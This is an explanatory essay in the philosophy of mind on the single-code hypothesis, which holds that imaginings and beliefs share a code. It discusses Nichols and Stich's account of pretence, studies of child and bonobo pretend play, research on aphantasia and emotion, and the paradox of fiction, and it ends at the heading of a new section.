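A child who makes pies out of mud knows that they are mud, but she reasons about them much as she would about real pies. If she "bakes" two and gives one to a friend, she concludes that she has one left, and she may warn the friend that a pie fresh from the "oven" is hot. Nichols and Stich explain this by proposing that imaginings and beliefs are in the same "code". Philosophers now call this the single-code hypothesis, though Liao and Gendler trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Alan Leslie, the psychologist who ran the make-believe tea party.

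### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis makes one claim about content and another about processing. The content claim is that imaginings get their content in the same way beliefs do. Philosophers disagree about what gives mental representations their content, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on which account is right. It implies only that if some fact about Ruth's mind and its history makes her belief represent a burglar, the same kind of fact makes Tom's imagining represent one.

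The processing claim is that any mechanism that works on both beliefs and imaginings treats the two alike. Nichols's *Just the imagination* predicts that such a mechanism should produce similar outputs whether someone believes or imagines that p. Nichols and Stich consider the processing claim the more important one for explaining pretence. Nichols took it up again in *Imagining and believing: The promise of a single code* (2004).

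Beliefs and imaginings are roughly like two text files in the same format, one in a folder of news reports and the other in a folder of short stories. A spelling checker that opens both folders corrects both files in the same way because they share a format. An editor looking for news to print opens only the first folder, so the short story doesn't get printed as news.

The shared code need not be a "language of thought", an inner language whose sentences people think in. If some beliefs turned out to be more like maps than sentences, proponents of the hypothesis could say that the matching imaginings are like maps too.

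The processing claim also allows some mechanisms to work on beliefs but not on imaginings. In Nichols and Stich's account, the practical reasoning system takes beliefs and desires as input but not imaginings. Ruth therefore calls the police and Tom doesn't, even if their representations of the burglar have the same format. Allowing such exceptions makes the claim more plausible but harder to test. Whenever a mechanism seems to respond to beliefs and not to imaginings, a defender can say that it takes only beliefs as input. Unless the defender has an independent reason to think so, the claim becomes empty.

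"Alike" also leaves room for small differences. Ziva Kunda (1987) gave people supposed evidence that caffeine was bad for them, and heavy caffeine users were much less likely to believe it than light users. Nichols and Stich suggest that wishing something were false may interfere with how people revise their beliefs but have much less influence on how they revise what they imagine. A heavy coffee drinker might readily work out what would follow if coffee were harmful but resist concluding that it is.

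### How an imagined situation develops

Nichols and Stich add three components to the ordinary picture of beliefs, desires and reasoning. One is the Possible World Box, a workspace in which the mind builds a temporary description of how things would be if certain assumptions were true. The person need not believe these assumptions or want them to be true. Despite the box's name, the assumptions can even be impossible, such as that there is a greatest prime number. Nichols and Stich think people also use the box to make conditional plans, reason about hypothetical situations and work out what others are thinking, and that it may have evolved for one of these purposes rather than for play.

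Kind compares the roles that philosophers have given imagining in understanding other minds, pretence, responding to fiction and judging what is possible, and concludes that these roles call for different mental activities. Nichols and Stich could answer that one store can serve several activities. People use their beliefs to plan a journey, follow a conversation and do a crossword, and nobody concludes that they need a separate Belief Box for each.

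An episode of pretence begins when a premise enters the Possible World Box. If a child is pretending that a banana is a telephone, the premise is roughly *this is a telephone*. She also needs her ordinary knowledge of telephones to work out that one end goes near her ear and the other near her mouth, or that the thing rings when someone wants to talk to her. Nichols and Stich therefore suppose that the contents of the Belief Box are also available in the Possible World Box. The same inference mechanism that forms new beliefs then draws conclusions from the premise and the beliefs together.

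But the child also believes that the thing in her hand is a banana and that bananas are not telephones. If these beliefs were included with the rest, the inference mechanism would produce repeated contradictions. Nichols and Stich point out that the mind already faces a similar problem whenever someone learns something new. In their example, Nichols believes that his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her. When he hears the bear hit the floor, followed by giggling, he at once stops believing that she is asleep, but most of his other beliefs don't change. Some part of the mind must make these changes, and Nichols and Stich call it the *UpDater*. They think it is probably part of the inference mechanism.

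In pretence, the UpDater treats the premise like a newly acquired belief. It removes or alters whatever clashes with the premise in the Possible World Box, but leaves the Belief Box alone. Nichols and Stich also describe a version in which the UpDater lets in only beliefs that are both consistent with the premise and relevant to it. This would keep the child's beliefs about dinosaurs out of her telephone call, but the UpDater would then also have to determine which beliefs are relevant.

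Inference cannot supply everything that people imagine. In one recorded game, a girl called Val, aged four years and seven months, put some shoes in a toy oven and served them as chicken. The premise that she was the mother did not imply that dinner would be chicken. Nichols and Stich propose a *Script Elaborator* to fill in such details, named after "scripts", which are packets of knowledge about how familiar situations usually unfold. All the students who acted out a visit to a fast-food restaurant followed the same script of ordering, then paying for and collecting the food, then eating.

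A script leaves many choices open. One student pretended to work at Wendy's, an American hamburger chain, so her customer could ask for various kinds of hamburger but not for tacos. The customer chose a small hamburger with ketchup because she always has ketchup. Other students chose things they would never do in real life. One man played a rude diner and explained that "playing is more fun". Another, playing a waiter, pretended to crush peppercorns with his heel.

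Imagining can differ from believing even if the two share a code, because the Script Elaborator adds to what we imagine and not to what we believe. Val can decide that the shoes are chicken, but she can't fill a gap in her beliefs about tonight's real dinner by deciding what it will be.

### The tea party and the cashier

In Leslie's experiment, a child "fills" two toy cups with tea or juice from a bottle. The experimenter says "Watch this!", turns one cup upside down, shakes it for a second and puts it back beside the other. He then asks the child to point to the full cup and to the empty cup. Two-year-olds pick the cup he turned over as the empty one. Suppose that cup is green and the other is red. On Nichols and Stich's theory, the child would reach her answer roughly as follows.

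1. The premise *we are having a tea party* enters the Possible World Box.
2. The child's beliefs about cups and liquids become available there, including the belief that liquid falls out of a cup when someone turns it over.
3. When she "fills" the cups, *the green cup is full* and *the red cup is full* enter the box. She can see that both cups are really empty, but the UpDater keeps this belief out because it clashes with what she is imagining.
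4. The experimenter turns the green cup upside down. She sees him do it and believes that he has done it. This belief doesn't clash with the game, so it enters the Possible World Box too.
5. From *the green cup is full*, *he has turned the green cup upside down* and her belief about liquids, the inference mechanism concludes that *the green cup is empty*.
6. The UpDater removes *the green cup is full*. Nothing has happened to the red cup, so *the red cup is full* stays.
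7. When the experimenter asks for the empty cup, she points to the green one.

Her beliefs about the real cups could not have given her this answer, because she believes that both are empty. Those beliefs give her no reason to pick out one cup as empty, let alone the other as full. She both believes and imagines that the green cup is empty, but only the imagining comes from an inference.

Steps 3 and 4 show how selective the UpDater has to be. Throughout the game, the child sees that the cups are empty and watches what the experimenter does. The UpDater must add his actions to the imagined situation but leave out what she sees inside the cups.

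One of Nichols and Stich's fast-food scenes involved a more exact inference. A student playing the cashier told a customer that his order came to $4.85. The customer handed over $20 in play money, and the cashier gave him $15.15 in change, saying, "Out of $20; that's $15.15." There was no food and no real bill. The price came from the game, but the rule for subtracting it came from what the cashier knew about arithmetic:

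$20.00 − $4.85 = $15.15

A real cashier who believed that the order cost $4.85 would have done the same sum. The student was free to invent the price, and he could have pretended to be bad at arithmetic or to cheat the customer. But once he was playing an honest and competent cashier, the right change followed from the price he had invented.

### A separate store and a shared code

The separate store explains why pretense is quarantined from belief. After pretending that there is a burglar in the basement, people don't believe there is one, because the representation never entered their Belief Box.

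Without a separate store for imagined premises, quarantine is hard to explain. Nichols and Stich read Robert Gordon and John Barker as claiming that people add the premise of a pretence directly to their beliefs. Someone who pretends that there is a burglar in the basement also believes that nobody is there, since otherwise he would stop playing and deal with the burglar. His Belief Box would then contain contradictory representations, and the imagined one would still be there after the game ended. One could avoid this by giving imagined premises a special mark that stops the mind from treating them as beliefs. Nichols and Stich reply that marking the premises amounts to putting them in a separate "box", because being in a separate box only means having different causes and effects.

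Leslie wanted to explain why children don't suffer "representational abuse", in which pretending that a banana is a telephone would spoil their understanding of bananas and telephones. He considered giving pretence a code of its own, but then a child couldn't easily combine what she was pretending with what she knew. He proposed instead that the mind copies an ordinary representation and puts the copy in something like quotation marks, which cut it off from its usual causes and effects. Nichols and Stich regard this part of Leslie's theory as equivalent to part of their own.

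Nichols and Stich reject another part of Leslie's account. Leslie thought that the full representation behind the tea party had a form like *I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea"*, so a child would need a concept of pretending before she could pretend. They compare pretending with wanting. A thirsty toddler reaches for water because she wants to drink, and she needs no concept of wanting. In the same way, they argue, *this cup contains tea* is enough for pretence if it is in the right box. They need this simpler form for the single-code hypothesis, on which the child's imagining can have exactly the content that a belief would have.

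The shared code explains why people can reason so well about what they imagine. But the cashier's correct change doesn't prove that his imaginings and beliefs shared a format. His mind might have translated the imagined price into the format of belief, done the sum and translated the result back. The evidence shows directly that people draw the same kinds of conclusion from imaginings as from beliefs, and the case for a shared format is that it explains this without translation.

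Children show the same pattern in games other than tea parties. Liao and Gendler report that by eighteen months, many children can watch an adult pretend to wash two dolls, pick out the one that is "still wet" and dry it. Between 24 and 28 months, children begin to link imagined events in chains. If a blue block is a car and it hits a "tree", they may treat the tree as uprooted. By the age of four, they can keep track of two people's games at once. If you pretend that some pebbles are apples and I pretend that they are plums, they understand that you are baking an apple cake while I am baking a plum cake. A single undivided store would mix these up, making every pebble both an apple and a plum. So the Possible World Box must somehow keep imagined situations separate from each other, as well as from beliefs.

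### A bonobo's tea party

Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, ran a version of the tea party with an ape who could communicate with more than 300 symbols and respond to spoken English. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty pitcher into two empty, transparent cups, then pretended to tip the juice out of one. When the experimenter asked, "Where's the juice?", Kanzi pointed more often than not to the cup that still "held" some. A later experiment with imaginary grapes had similar results.

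Kanzi might have thought the cups contained real juice he couldn't see. To test this, the researchers let him choose between a cup of real juice and an empty cup they had "filled" with pretend juice. He chose the real juice about 78% of the time. Bastos and Krupenye conclude that he could represent pretend objects, and that this capacity probably goes back six to nine million years, to the common ancestor of humans and other apes.

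If they are right, Kanzi had both abilities that Nichols and Stich's theory explains in children. He used what he knew about pouring to work out where the imaginary juice was, and he distinguished it from the real juice.

Other explanations remain possible. Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026) reports that Kanzi was right less than 70% of the time when asked to find imaginary juice and grapes, and he would have been right half the time by guessing. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, an expert quoted there, thinks this is to be expected in a task that makes it so easy to lose attention. Daniel Povinelli, a biologist, asked whether Kanzi was responding to something simpler, such as which cup the experimenter had touched last. An ape that avoided the cup the experimenter had most recently tipped would often be right without imagining anything.

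Juan Carlos Gómez, a psychologist who admires the study, suggests that Kanzi may have learned to point to cups with something in them. Faced with two cups that looked empty, he may have chosen the one nobody had turned over, in case it held something he couldn't see. The choice between real and pretend juice doesn't fully exclude this, because an ape who thought that a cup *might* contain juice would still prefer a cup in which he could see some. If Gómez's explanation is right, Kanzi had an uncertain belief about the real cup and wasn't imagining juice in it.

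Similar doubts could arise about a two-year-old who points to a cup, but children also dry the wet doll, invent new events and talk about the game. Kanzi died in March 2025, so nobody can test him further. Even if he did imagine the juice, he lived among people and used symbols for most of his life, so other bonobos may not be able to.

### The code that imagery shares with perception

Neuroscientists also speak of a shared code, but they mean one shared by mental imagery and *perception*. Wadia and colleagues' 2026 study in *Science*, for example, is titled "A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex". Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) explains that in this code each neuron responds to one dimension along which objects can vary, and the activity of many neurons together specifies a particular object, much as coordinates specify a place.

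The participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to monitor their seizures. The researchers first recorded how the neurons responded to pictures. Nautilus' *The Biological Basis of Imagination* (2026) reports that they could work out what 80% of the neurons were responding to. They checked the code by generating new images with AI and correctly predicting the brain's responses. They then asked the patients to close their eyes and imagine some of the objects they had seen. Wadia told Michigan Public, in *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), that the neurons active in both tasks responded "with roughly equal strength" when patients imagined an object. The researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from this activity.

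Earlier studies had found similar evidence. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* cites several in which computer programs trained to identify what people were seeing from their brain activity could also identify what people were only imagining. It is less clear how much of the visual system people use when they imagine things. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* describes a study in which eight people imagined scenes and speech during more than 60 hours of brain scans. Imagining overlapped with perceiving in areas that interpret what people see and hear, but not in the early sensory areas. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* also found no significant activity in early visual areas during imagery, though it notes that they may still have been involved. Neither result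 conflicts with the *Science* study, which recorded from a later stage of visual processing.

These studies are about imagistic imagining, while the single-code hypothesis is about attitude imagining. Wadia's patients recalled objects they had just seen, and the task did not require them to treat the objects as fictional.

An image also leaves open much of what a person imagines. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same image of a suitcase in a living room can serve for imagining the suitcase alone or with a cat hidden behind it. Someone who imagines the cat can infer that the suitcase will wobble if the cat leans on it, even though the image does not show the cat. The single-code hypothesis is about such inferences, which a complete account of the visual code would not explain.

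### Which beliefs have to change

The UpDater is the least developed part of Nichols and Stich's theory. When someone learns a new fact, some of her beliefs have to change and most don't, and nobody has explained in detail how the mind finds the right ones without checking them all. Cognitive scientists call this the *frame problem*. Nichols and Stich admit that they have no idea how the UpDater solves it. They argue that this is no objection to their theory of pretence, because people update their beliefs quickly and fairly accurately, and every theory of the mind needs a mechanism that does this.

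This reply is good but incomplete, because some premises make the UpDater's job harder. Suppose Tom believes that every door and window is locked, and then imagines that there is a burglar in the basement. Some of his beliefs about the house can't carry over into the imagined scenario. The burglar may have broken a window, stolen a key or hidden in the house since the afternoon, and the premise doesn't determine which. Ruth, who faces the same question about a real burglar, can check the windows, but Tom has to choose an explanation, so part of the UpDater's work passes to the Script Elaborator.

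Impossible premises are harder still. If a student supposes that there is a greatest prime number, her premise contradicts ordinary arithmetic. An UpDater that removed everything incompatible with the premise would have to remove some of that arithmetic. But she needs arithmetic to draw any interesting conclusion from the premise, including the contradiction that shows it to be false. So the UpDater must sometimes leave a contradiction in place, at least until someone notices it. It may do the same with beliefs, since people can hold inconsistent beliefs for years without noticing.

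### What someone imagines about a banana

If imaginings and beliefs share a code, they should also be able to share a *logical form*, the structure that determines what follows from them. Some imaginings clearly do, such as *Hamlet is the Prince of Denmark*, which has the same form as the belief *Charles is the Prince of Wales*. Imaginings about props are more difficult. When someone pretends that a banana is a telephone, the obvious candidate for the imagining is *this banana is a telephone*, which has the same form as the belief *this animal is a mammal*. But bananas are edible and have skins that peel off, so anyone who reasoned from *this banana is a telephone* should conclude that some telephones are edible and have skins that peel off.

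Nichols and Stich asked some of their students about this while the students were holding the banana. The students said they were not pretending that anyone could eat or peel a telephone. Nichols and Stich therefore suggest that the imagining is simply *this is a telephone*, where "this" refers to the banana without describing it as one. People have beliefs of the same form, as when someone sees smoke coming from a machine and thinks, "*That's* going to explode." The word "that" picks out the machine even if she doesn't know what kind of machine it is.

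The suggestion fits what the students said, although there were very few of them and the question may have seemed to invite silly answers. Paul Harris, a developmental psychologist, raised the complication that children are more likely to use a banana than an orange as a telephone, so the prop's shape matters even if the imagining doesn't describe it as a banana. Nichols and Stich answer that the features of objects influence beliefs of this form too. Someone who thinks, "This is bigger than that," is responding to the sizes of the two things.

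### Fiction and fact

In *Harnessing the Imagination*, Galgut (2014) argues against a single code, claiming that imagination, especially literary imagination, often works very differently from ordinary thought. Readers certainly don't always reason about characters as they would about real people. If every clue in the second chapter of a murder mystery points to the butler, an experienced reader will conclude that he is innocent, even though a detective with the same clues about a real butler would probably arrest him.

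This case is not a serious problem for the hypothesis. The reader knows how murder mysteries usually go, so she reasons from a premise that the detective doesn't have. Her conclusion may also be an ordinary belief about the story rather than an imagining.

Walton's example of *Othello* supports Galgut's side better. Othello, a soldier, says in magnificent verse that he is a poor speaker. Anyone who believed that a real general talked like this would conclude that he had an extraordinary gift for language. The audience draws no such conclusion about Othello, and someone who did would have misunderstood the play. If the audience imagines that he speaks in verse, the inference mechanism seems to treat this imagining differently from the matching belief.

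A defender can say that the audience doesn't imagine Othello speaking in verse. The actor speaks in verse, but in the world of the play Othello talks like a soldier, so nothing in the Possible World Box implies that he is a poet. That is probably right about *Othello*. But the defence works only if we can tell what the audience imagines without relying on the conclusions it draws. Otherwise, whenever people failed to draw an expected conclusion, a defender could say that they hadn't imagined the premise.

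Nichols acknowledges that the processing claim seems to have clear counterexamples, because imagining something and believing it often have quite different psychological effects. These differences don't refute the claim if the person's other beliefs and desires also differ, or if the mechanism responsible takes only beliefs as input. Emotion offers a more direct test, because Nichols and Stich suspect that emotional systems take input from both boxes. If they do, imagining a burglar in the basement should, other things being equal, affect Tom's emotions in much the same way as believing there is one affects Ruth's.

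## Emotional response to what is only imagined

The prediction that Tom's imagining should move him much as Ruth's belief moves her assumes both that the single-code hypothesis is true and that emotional systems take input from imaginings as well as beliefs. If the prediction is wrong, either assumption could be false. For example, if Tom stays calm because his emotional systems respond only to beliefs, his calm is not evidence that his imaginings are in a different code.

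Many philosophers accept the prediction, at least roughly. Langland-Hassan's *Explaining Imagination* (2020) quotes several of them before arguing against them. Aaron Meskin and Jonathan Weinberg, for example, hold that when a reader learns of a horrible misfortune in *Anna Karenina*, her imagining can activate her emotional systems just as a belief about a real woman would.

### Emotions produced in the laboratory

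Psychologists often produce emotions by asking people to imagine things. In *Health anxiety amplifies fearful responses to illness-related imagery*, participants' mean anxiety rating was 6.90 for the frightening scenes they imagined and 1.40 for the neutral ones. The researchers found no evidence that the two kinds of scene differed in vividness, so vividness probably doesn't explain the difference. But people who have just imagined something frightening can guess that they are supposed to report fear.

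Bodily responses are harder to produce on demand than self-reports. In *Sex Differences in Jealousy*, Buss, Larsen and colleagues (1992) measured pulse, sweating and frowning in 55 students while they imagined three scenes for 20 seconds each: walking to class, their romantic partner having sex with someone else, and their partner falling in love with someone else. Compared with the neutral walking scene, men's pulses were 4.76 beats per minute faster when they imagined the sex and 3.00 faster when they imagined the love. Women's pulses were 2.25 faster for the sex and 2.57 faster for the love.

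These figures are only indirect evidence for the prediction, because the study compared one imagined scenario with another. A full test would also need students who *believed* that their partners had been unfaithful. The researchers also told students, "Try to feel the feelings you would have if this happened to you," so some of the effect may come from trying to feel jealous rather than from imagining the infidelity.

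In *Psychophysiological Responses to Imagined Infidelity*, Harris (2000) repeated the experiment with the same instructions but had students imagine each scene for a minute. Men's heart rates rose by 1.40 beats per minute for the sexual scene and 0.11 for the emotional one, and women's rose by 0.69 and 1.12. Blood pressure also rose. The changes in heart rate were smaller than in the original experiment, perhaps partly because Harris averaged over a longer period and compared the scenes with rest instead of a neutral image.

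Harris also found that men reacted more strongly to sexual scenes than to emotional ones even when the scenes involved no infidelity, so the extra reaction in Buss's study may not have been jealousy. Fear, anger and happiness all make the heart beat faster, so a faster heartbeat alone doesn't show which emotion someone feels. The two studies support the idea that imagining something can affect the body, but they don't establish that it produces the same emotion as believing it.

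### Whether imagery does the work

The students were also forming mental images, and these may have moved them more than the attitude they took to the scene. Van Leeuwen argues that imagery triggers emotion automatically because it uses perceptual areas of the brain that are closely connected to areas involved in emotion. If so, people may respond emotionally to what they imagine because imagery resembles perception, whether or not attitude imagining shares a code with belief.

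People with aphantasia offer a way to test this. In *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021) measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, while participants read and imagined frightening stories. IFLScience reports that 22 participants had aphantasia and 24 did not. Skin conductance stayed flat in participants with aphantasia but not in the others. In a second experiment, the two groups responded similarly to frightening pictures, so people with aphantasia were not less responsive in general.

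In *Traces of Fear in Aphantasia*, the pseudonymous blogger Neurocritic (2020) pointed out that in an earlier version of the study, the participants with aphantasia were on average more than ten years older than the others, and the researchers did not report how much fear anyone felt. The age difference is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the groups did not differ in the same way when they responded to pictures. The missing ratings matter more, because a person can feel afraid without sweating.

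In some later studies, people with aphantasia reported their own feelings. *The role of visual imagery in story reading* compared how 47 people with aphantasia and 51 matched controls responded to the same short story. Those with aphantasia were less absorbed and felt less sympathy for the characters. In *Seeing Is Feeling*, Abdelrahman, Melcher and Ripollés (2025) played audio and video stories to 25 people with aphantasia and 25 without. The people with aphantasia reported less emotional engagement, though the groups did not differ significantly in cognitive engagement. The controls' hearts beat faster during audio than video, while the aphantasia group's heart rates were similar for both. The researchers attribute the controls' faster heartbeat to the effort of forming images, which would make heart rate a poor measure of emotion here.

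In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025) showed participants a Christmas bauble and a banana box, and paired one of them with electric shocks. Participants later heard descriptions of the objects and imagined them, without shocks. The study included 30 people with aphantasia, 44 controls, and 31 people who looked at a bright screen meant to disrupt their imagery. In all three groups, the object that had come with shocks at first produced a stronger skin response than the other object, and the difference faded with repeated imagining. The groups' skin responses did not differ significantly, but people with aphantasia reported less fear than controls (13.78 versus 30.00 on a scale from 0 to 100).

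Participants knew that they might get more shocks, so their bodily response may have come from that expectation rather than just from thinking of a feared object without picturing it. Someone reading a frightening story usually has no such real belief to be nervous about. People with aphantasia also reported less fear when they were looking at the objects and getting real shocks, so a lack of imagery during the imagining task can't fully explain their lower fear ratings.

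On balance, the evidence suggests that imagery strengthens emotional responses to stories. This doesn't refute the single-code hypothesis, because imagery may also strengthen emotional responses to beliefs. Ruth, for example, may be more afraid because she pictures the man beside the boiler. A better test would compare how people with aphantasia respond to a frightening report they believe and to the same report presented as fiction. If the report frightened them only when they believed it, that would count against the hypothesis. If their response was weak in both cases, their lack of imagery would explain the weakness, and belief and imagination could still share a code.

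### The paradox of fiction and the viewer who doesn't flee

In 1975 Colin Radford asked how people can be moved by the fate of characters they know to be fictional. Suppose someone reads an account of terrible suffering and grieves, then learns that the account is false. She can't go on grieving, and may feel cheated. Yet readers of *Anna Karenina* know from the beginning that Anna doesn't exist, and still pity her. Philosophers call this the *paradox of fiction*. Gregory Currie stated it as three plausible claims that cannot all be true.

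1. We have emotions about the situations of fictional characters.
2. To have an emotion about someone's situation, we must believe the propositions that describe it.
3. We do not believe the propositions that describe the situations of fictional characters.

Most philosophers reject claim 2, and the single-code hypothesis gives them a reason to. If imaginings enter the same emotional systems as beliefs, someone can pity Anna without believing that she exists.

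However, "must" in claim 2 could mean either that the emotion is impossible without the belief or that it is unreasonable without it. The hypothesis helps only with the first meaning. Radford concluded that emotional responses to fiction are irrational. Peter Lamarque replied that a mere thought, such as the thought of being stranded on a distant planet, can frighten people. Radford answered that the fear is still irrational because a thought can't hurt anyone.

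Tamar Gendler and Karson Kovakovich defend emotional responses to imagined situations by appealing to the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who had both emotional deficits and poor practical reasoning. They argue that planning well requires feeling something about situations that aren't real. Langland-Hassan objects that their argument explains why it is reasonable to worry about getting a parking ticket, but not why it is reasonable to pity Anna Karenina, since a reader has no decision to make about her.

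Kendall Walton rejects claim 1. In his best-known example, Charles watches a horror film in which green slime comes towards the camera. Charles is tense and his heart pounds, but he doesn't run out of the cinema. Walton holds that part of being afraid of something is being disposed to flee from it, so Charles does not fear the slime. He instead has a *quasi-emotion*, a state that can feel like fear and affect the body in the same way.

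Walton accepts that Charles's experience is intense and even "genuinely emotional", but denies that it is fear *of the slime*. Evidence that Charles is very agitated, such as measurements of his pulse or sweating, therefore could not refute Walton.

Nichols and Stich can explain why Charles stays in his seat the same way they explain why Tom doesn't call the police. Charles wants to be safe, but he doesn't believe any slime is near, so he has no reason to run. If he covers his eyes, he is acting on his belief that he is watching a film, since covering them would be a poor way to escape real slime. His emotional systems could still respond to the imagined slime as they would to slime he believed in.

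Walton could accept all this and still deny that Charles's state is fear. The remaining disagreement is about which features are essential to an emotion, and the answer may vary from one emotion to another. A person can regret leaving the basement door unlocked only if she believes she did, but it is less obvious that fear requires a belief in danger. Either way, Charles's failure to flee is not evidence against the hypothesis that imagining and believing share a code.

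### Laughing at the end of the world

Emotional responses also differ, and this is a more serious problem for the single-code hypothesis. When Langland-Hassan imagines lions attacking a circus crowd, he feels about as much as when he realises that the dishwasher needs emptying. He would be shocked if he believed it was happening.

Nichols discusses cases in which the emotional responses to imagining and believing something differ in kind, not just in strength. The black comedy *Dr. Strangelove* ends with nuclear war, and viewers laugh as a character played by Slim Pickens rides a bomb to his death. People who believed the world was ending would be horrified. Likewise, a philosophy student may find it interesting to consider what duties people would have if an asteroid had wiped out most of humanity.

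Nichols attributes the difference in emotion to desires, which influence what people recall and infer. The student strongly wants her family to be well. If she believed that the asteroid had struck, she would immediately think about her family and conclude that they were probably dead. She usually has no matching desire about her family in the imaginary scenario, so she thinks about duties and never draws that conclusion. Similarly, people who watch a black comedy want to enjoy the jokes, so they don't dwell on the deaths of billions. Their emotional systems receive different representations than they would if these people believed in the disaster, so the different emotions do not show that imagination and belief use different codes.

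Beliefs can also have little emotional effect when people don't think about what follows from them. Someone who reads that an earthquake has killed thousands of people in a distant country may believe it and feel very little. If she then thinks about one family searching for a child, she may become upset, even though she has learned nothing new.

Langland-Hassan has two objections to Nichols's account. A new belief can shock someone before she has worked out its consequences, as when she suddenly realises that she has neglected an important obligation. And films about alien invasions can show destruction in great detail without moving the viewer much. Nichols could answer the first objection by saying that people sometimes draw important conclusions very quickly. The second is harder to answer, because the film supplies the details that the philosophy student leaves out. A bored viewer may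 not want the people in the film to survive, but on Nichols's account this should matter only if it makes her imagine less.

Meskin and Weinberg explain the response to Anna by an imagining that enters the emotional systems as a belief would. Doggett and Egan can give desire a more direct role because they add i-desires, the imaginary desires they also use to explain pretence. Suppose two viewers imagine the same gangster escaping from the police. One is pleased because she has an i-desire that he escape, while the other is disappointed because she has an i-desire that the police catch him. If imagining alone produced the response, both should have felt the same, unless they elaborated what they imagined differently. Similarly, someone watching *Dr. Strangelove* might imagine the end of the world without an i-desire that the world survive.

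This explains the two viewers better, but it doesn't require i-desires. One viewer could have an ordinary desire that the gangster escape in the film, just as Kind thinks people have ordinary desires about Juliet. I-desires are also hard to identify independently. If the only evidence that someone lacks an i-desire for the world to survive is that she laughs, that lack does little to explain her laughter. For the single-code hypothesis, the kind of desire matters less than whether some desire helps to produce the emotion. Ruth wants her house to be safe, while Tom wants an exciting story, so they could react differently to a burglar even if they represented him in the same code.

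Another explanation, from *Imaginative Acceptance and Attending Emotionally to Fiction*, is that fiction arouses emotions only to the extent that people are not fully attending to the fact that it is fiction. Noticing its form, such as its style, keeps them partly aware of this fact and makes their emotions different from everyday ones. This fits *Dr. Strangelove* well, because a viewer who laughs at Pickens is enjoying a comic performance. It also fits the way frightened viewers calm themselves by thinking that it is only a film.

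Knowing that something is fictional may not be enough to prevent fear of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* describes the psychologist Paul Harris's view that very young children can be overcome by fear of witches they saw in a film, even if they know the witches aren't real. Older children and adults are usually better at controlling such feelings. If the same imagining frightens a child but not an adult, the difference may come from how well each can use the knowledge that it is fiction to control the fear.

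All these explanations are compatible with a shared code because they rely on some other difference between the imaginer and the believer. The laughter at *Dr. Strangelove* is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. But if desires, attention and elaboration almost always differ, a defender can explain away almost any result. Researchers can test the prediction only if they measure these factors separately or hold them constant.

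### Imagining a different ending

Langland-Hassan rejects the first assumption, that imaginings are among the inputs that produce our emotional responses to fiction. He argues that if imagining something sustained such a response, we should be able to end the response by no longer imagining that thing or by imagining the opposite, but we can't.

Suppose someone watching *Romeo and Juliet* feels despair as the lovers die. She can easily imagine that they survive and live happily ever after, but she will still feel despair. Or suppose she has enjoyed a romantic comedy and, during the credits, imagines that the couple soon separate over a misunderstanding. Her warm feeling remains. It would have gone if the film had contained three more minutes in which the couple separated. She imagines the separation in both cases, but she believes that it happens *in the film* only if the film includes those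 extra minutes.

One might reply that the viewer can't really imagine an ending that conflicts with the story. But she feels none of the difficulty people report when trying to imagine that something cruel is morally right. One might also say that once an imagining has caused an emotion, further imagining can't undo it, just as buying another lottery ticket can't undo a win. Langland-Hassan answers that emotions do change during a film, since viewers' anxiety about a heroine in danger disappears when they see her escape. If imagining the danger made them anxious, imagining the escape should relieve them.

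On Langland-Hassan's account, the viewer is sad because she has an ordinary belief that the lovers die in the play and an ordinary desire that they live in the play. He therefore rejects claim 3 of the paradox. People who have seen *The Big Lebowski* believe that *in the film* its hero, The Dude, hates the Eagles. This belief is true, even though it is false that The Dude hates the Eagles, because there is no such man. For Langland-Hassan, only the proposition about what is true in the film correctly describes the character's situation.

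This account also explains why emotional responses to fiction can be reasonable. The grief in Radford's example depended on a belief that the suffering was real, so learning that it wasn't removed the reason for grief. A viewer who already knows that an alien invasion film is fiction can't lose her reason for mild anxiety by being told so. But if she learned that she was watching live news, her mild anxiety and amusement would no longer be appropriate.

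Fiction also has its own standards for which emotions are appropriate. Laughing at the killer rabbit in *Monty Python and the Holy Grail* is appropriate because the film's creators meant it to be funny, though a real rabbit that killed people would not be funny. The same standard applies to *Dr. Strangelove*, so Langland-Hassan can explain viewers' laughter without comparing what they imagine with what they would believe in a real war.

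His argument about changed endings is less decisive than it looks. While the viewer imagines that Romeo survives, the actor is still dying in front of her, so she may go on imagining his death as well. People can keep several imagined situations separate, as the children playing with pebbles do, so the happy ending she invents could exist alongside the sad one. But this doesn't explain why three extra minutes of film would replace the comedy's happy ending. Someone who thinks imagining causes the emotion could reply that the viewer's beliefs about the film determine which imagined ending she treats as the story's real one, but that the imagining still moves her. This reply gives beliefs about the fiction a larger role than the simple version of the single-code theory does.

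Greg and Eric's hike counts against Langland-Hassan's view. The boys felt relieved about the bear, but their parents, who had the same beliefs about the game and weren't imagining anything, did not. Langland-Hassan could reply that the boys care about what happens in the game and their parents don't. Deciding between these explanations would require a parent who cares about the game as much as the boys do but keeps track of it without imagining anything.

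The laboratory studies are harder for Langland-Hassan to explain this way, because the pulses of Buss's students rose when they imagined an infidelity on request, without being told a story. He accepts that imagining something can sometimes produce roughly the emotion that believing it would, though he thinks such imagining consists of more basic states. He could add that the students were thinking about something that might really happen to them, which is an ordinary reason to be upset. That reply wouldn't work for a scene the person knew to be impossible.

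If Langland-Hassan is right that people cry at *Romeo and Juliet* because of their beliefs about the play, their tears are not evidence for a shared code. A viewer's failure to cheer herself up by imagining a happier ending is not evidence against one either, since it would show only that her emotional systems were not taking that imagining as input.

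## Theories without a separate attitude of imagining

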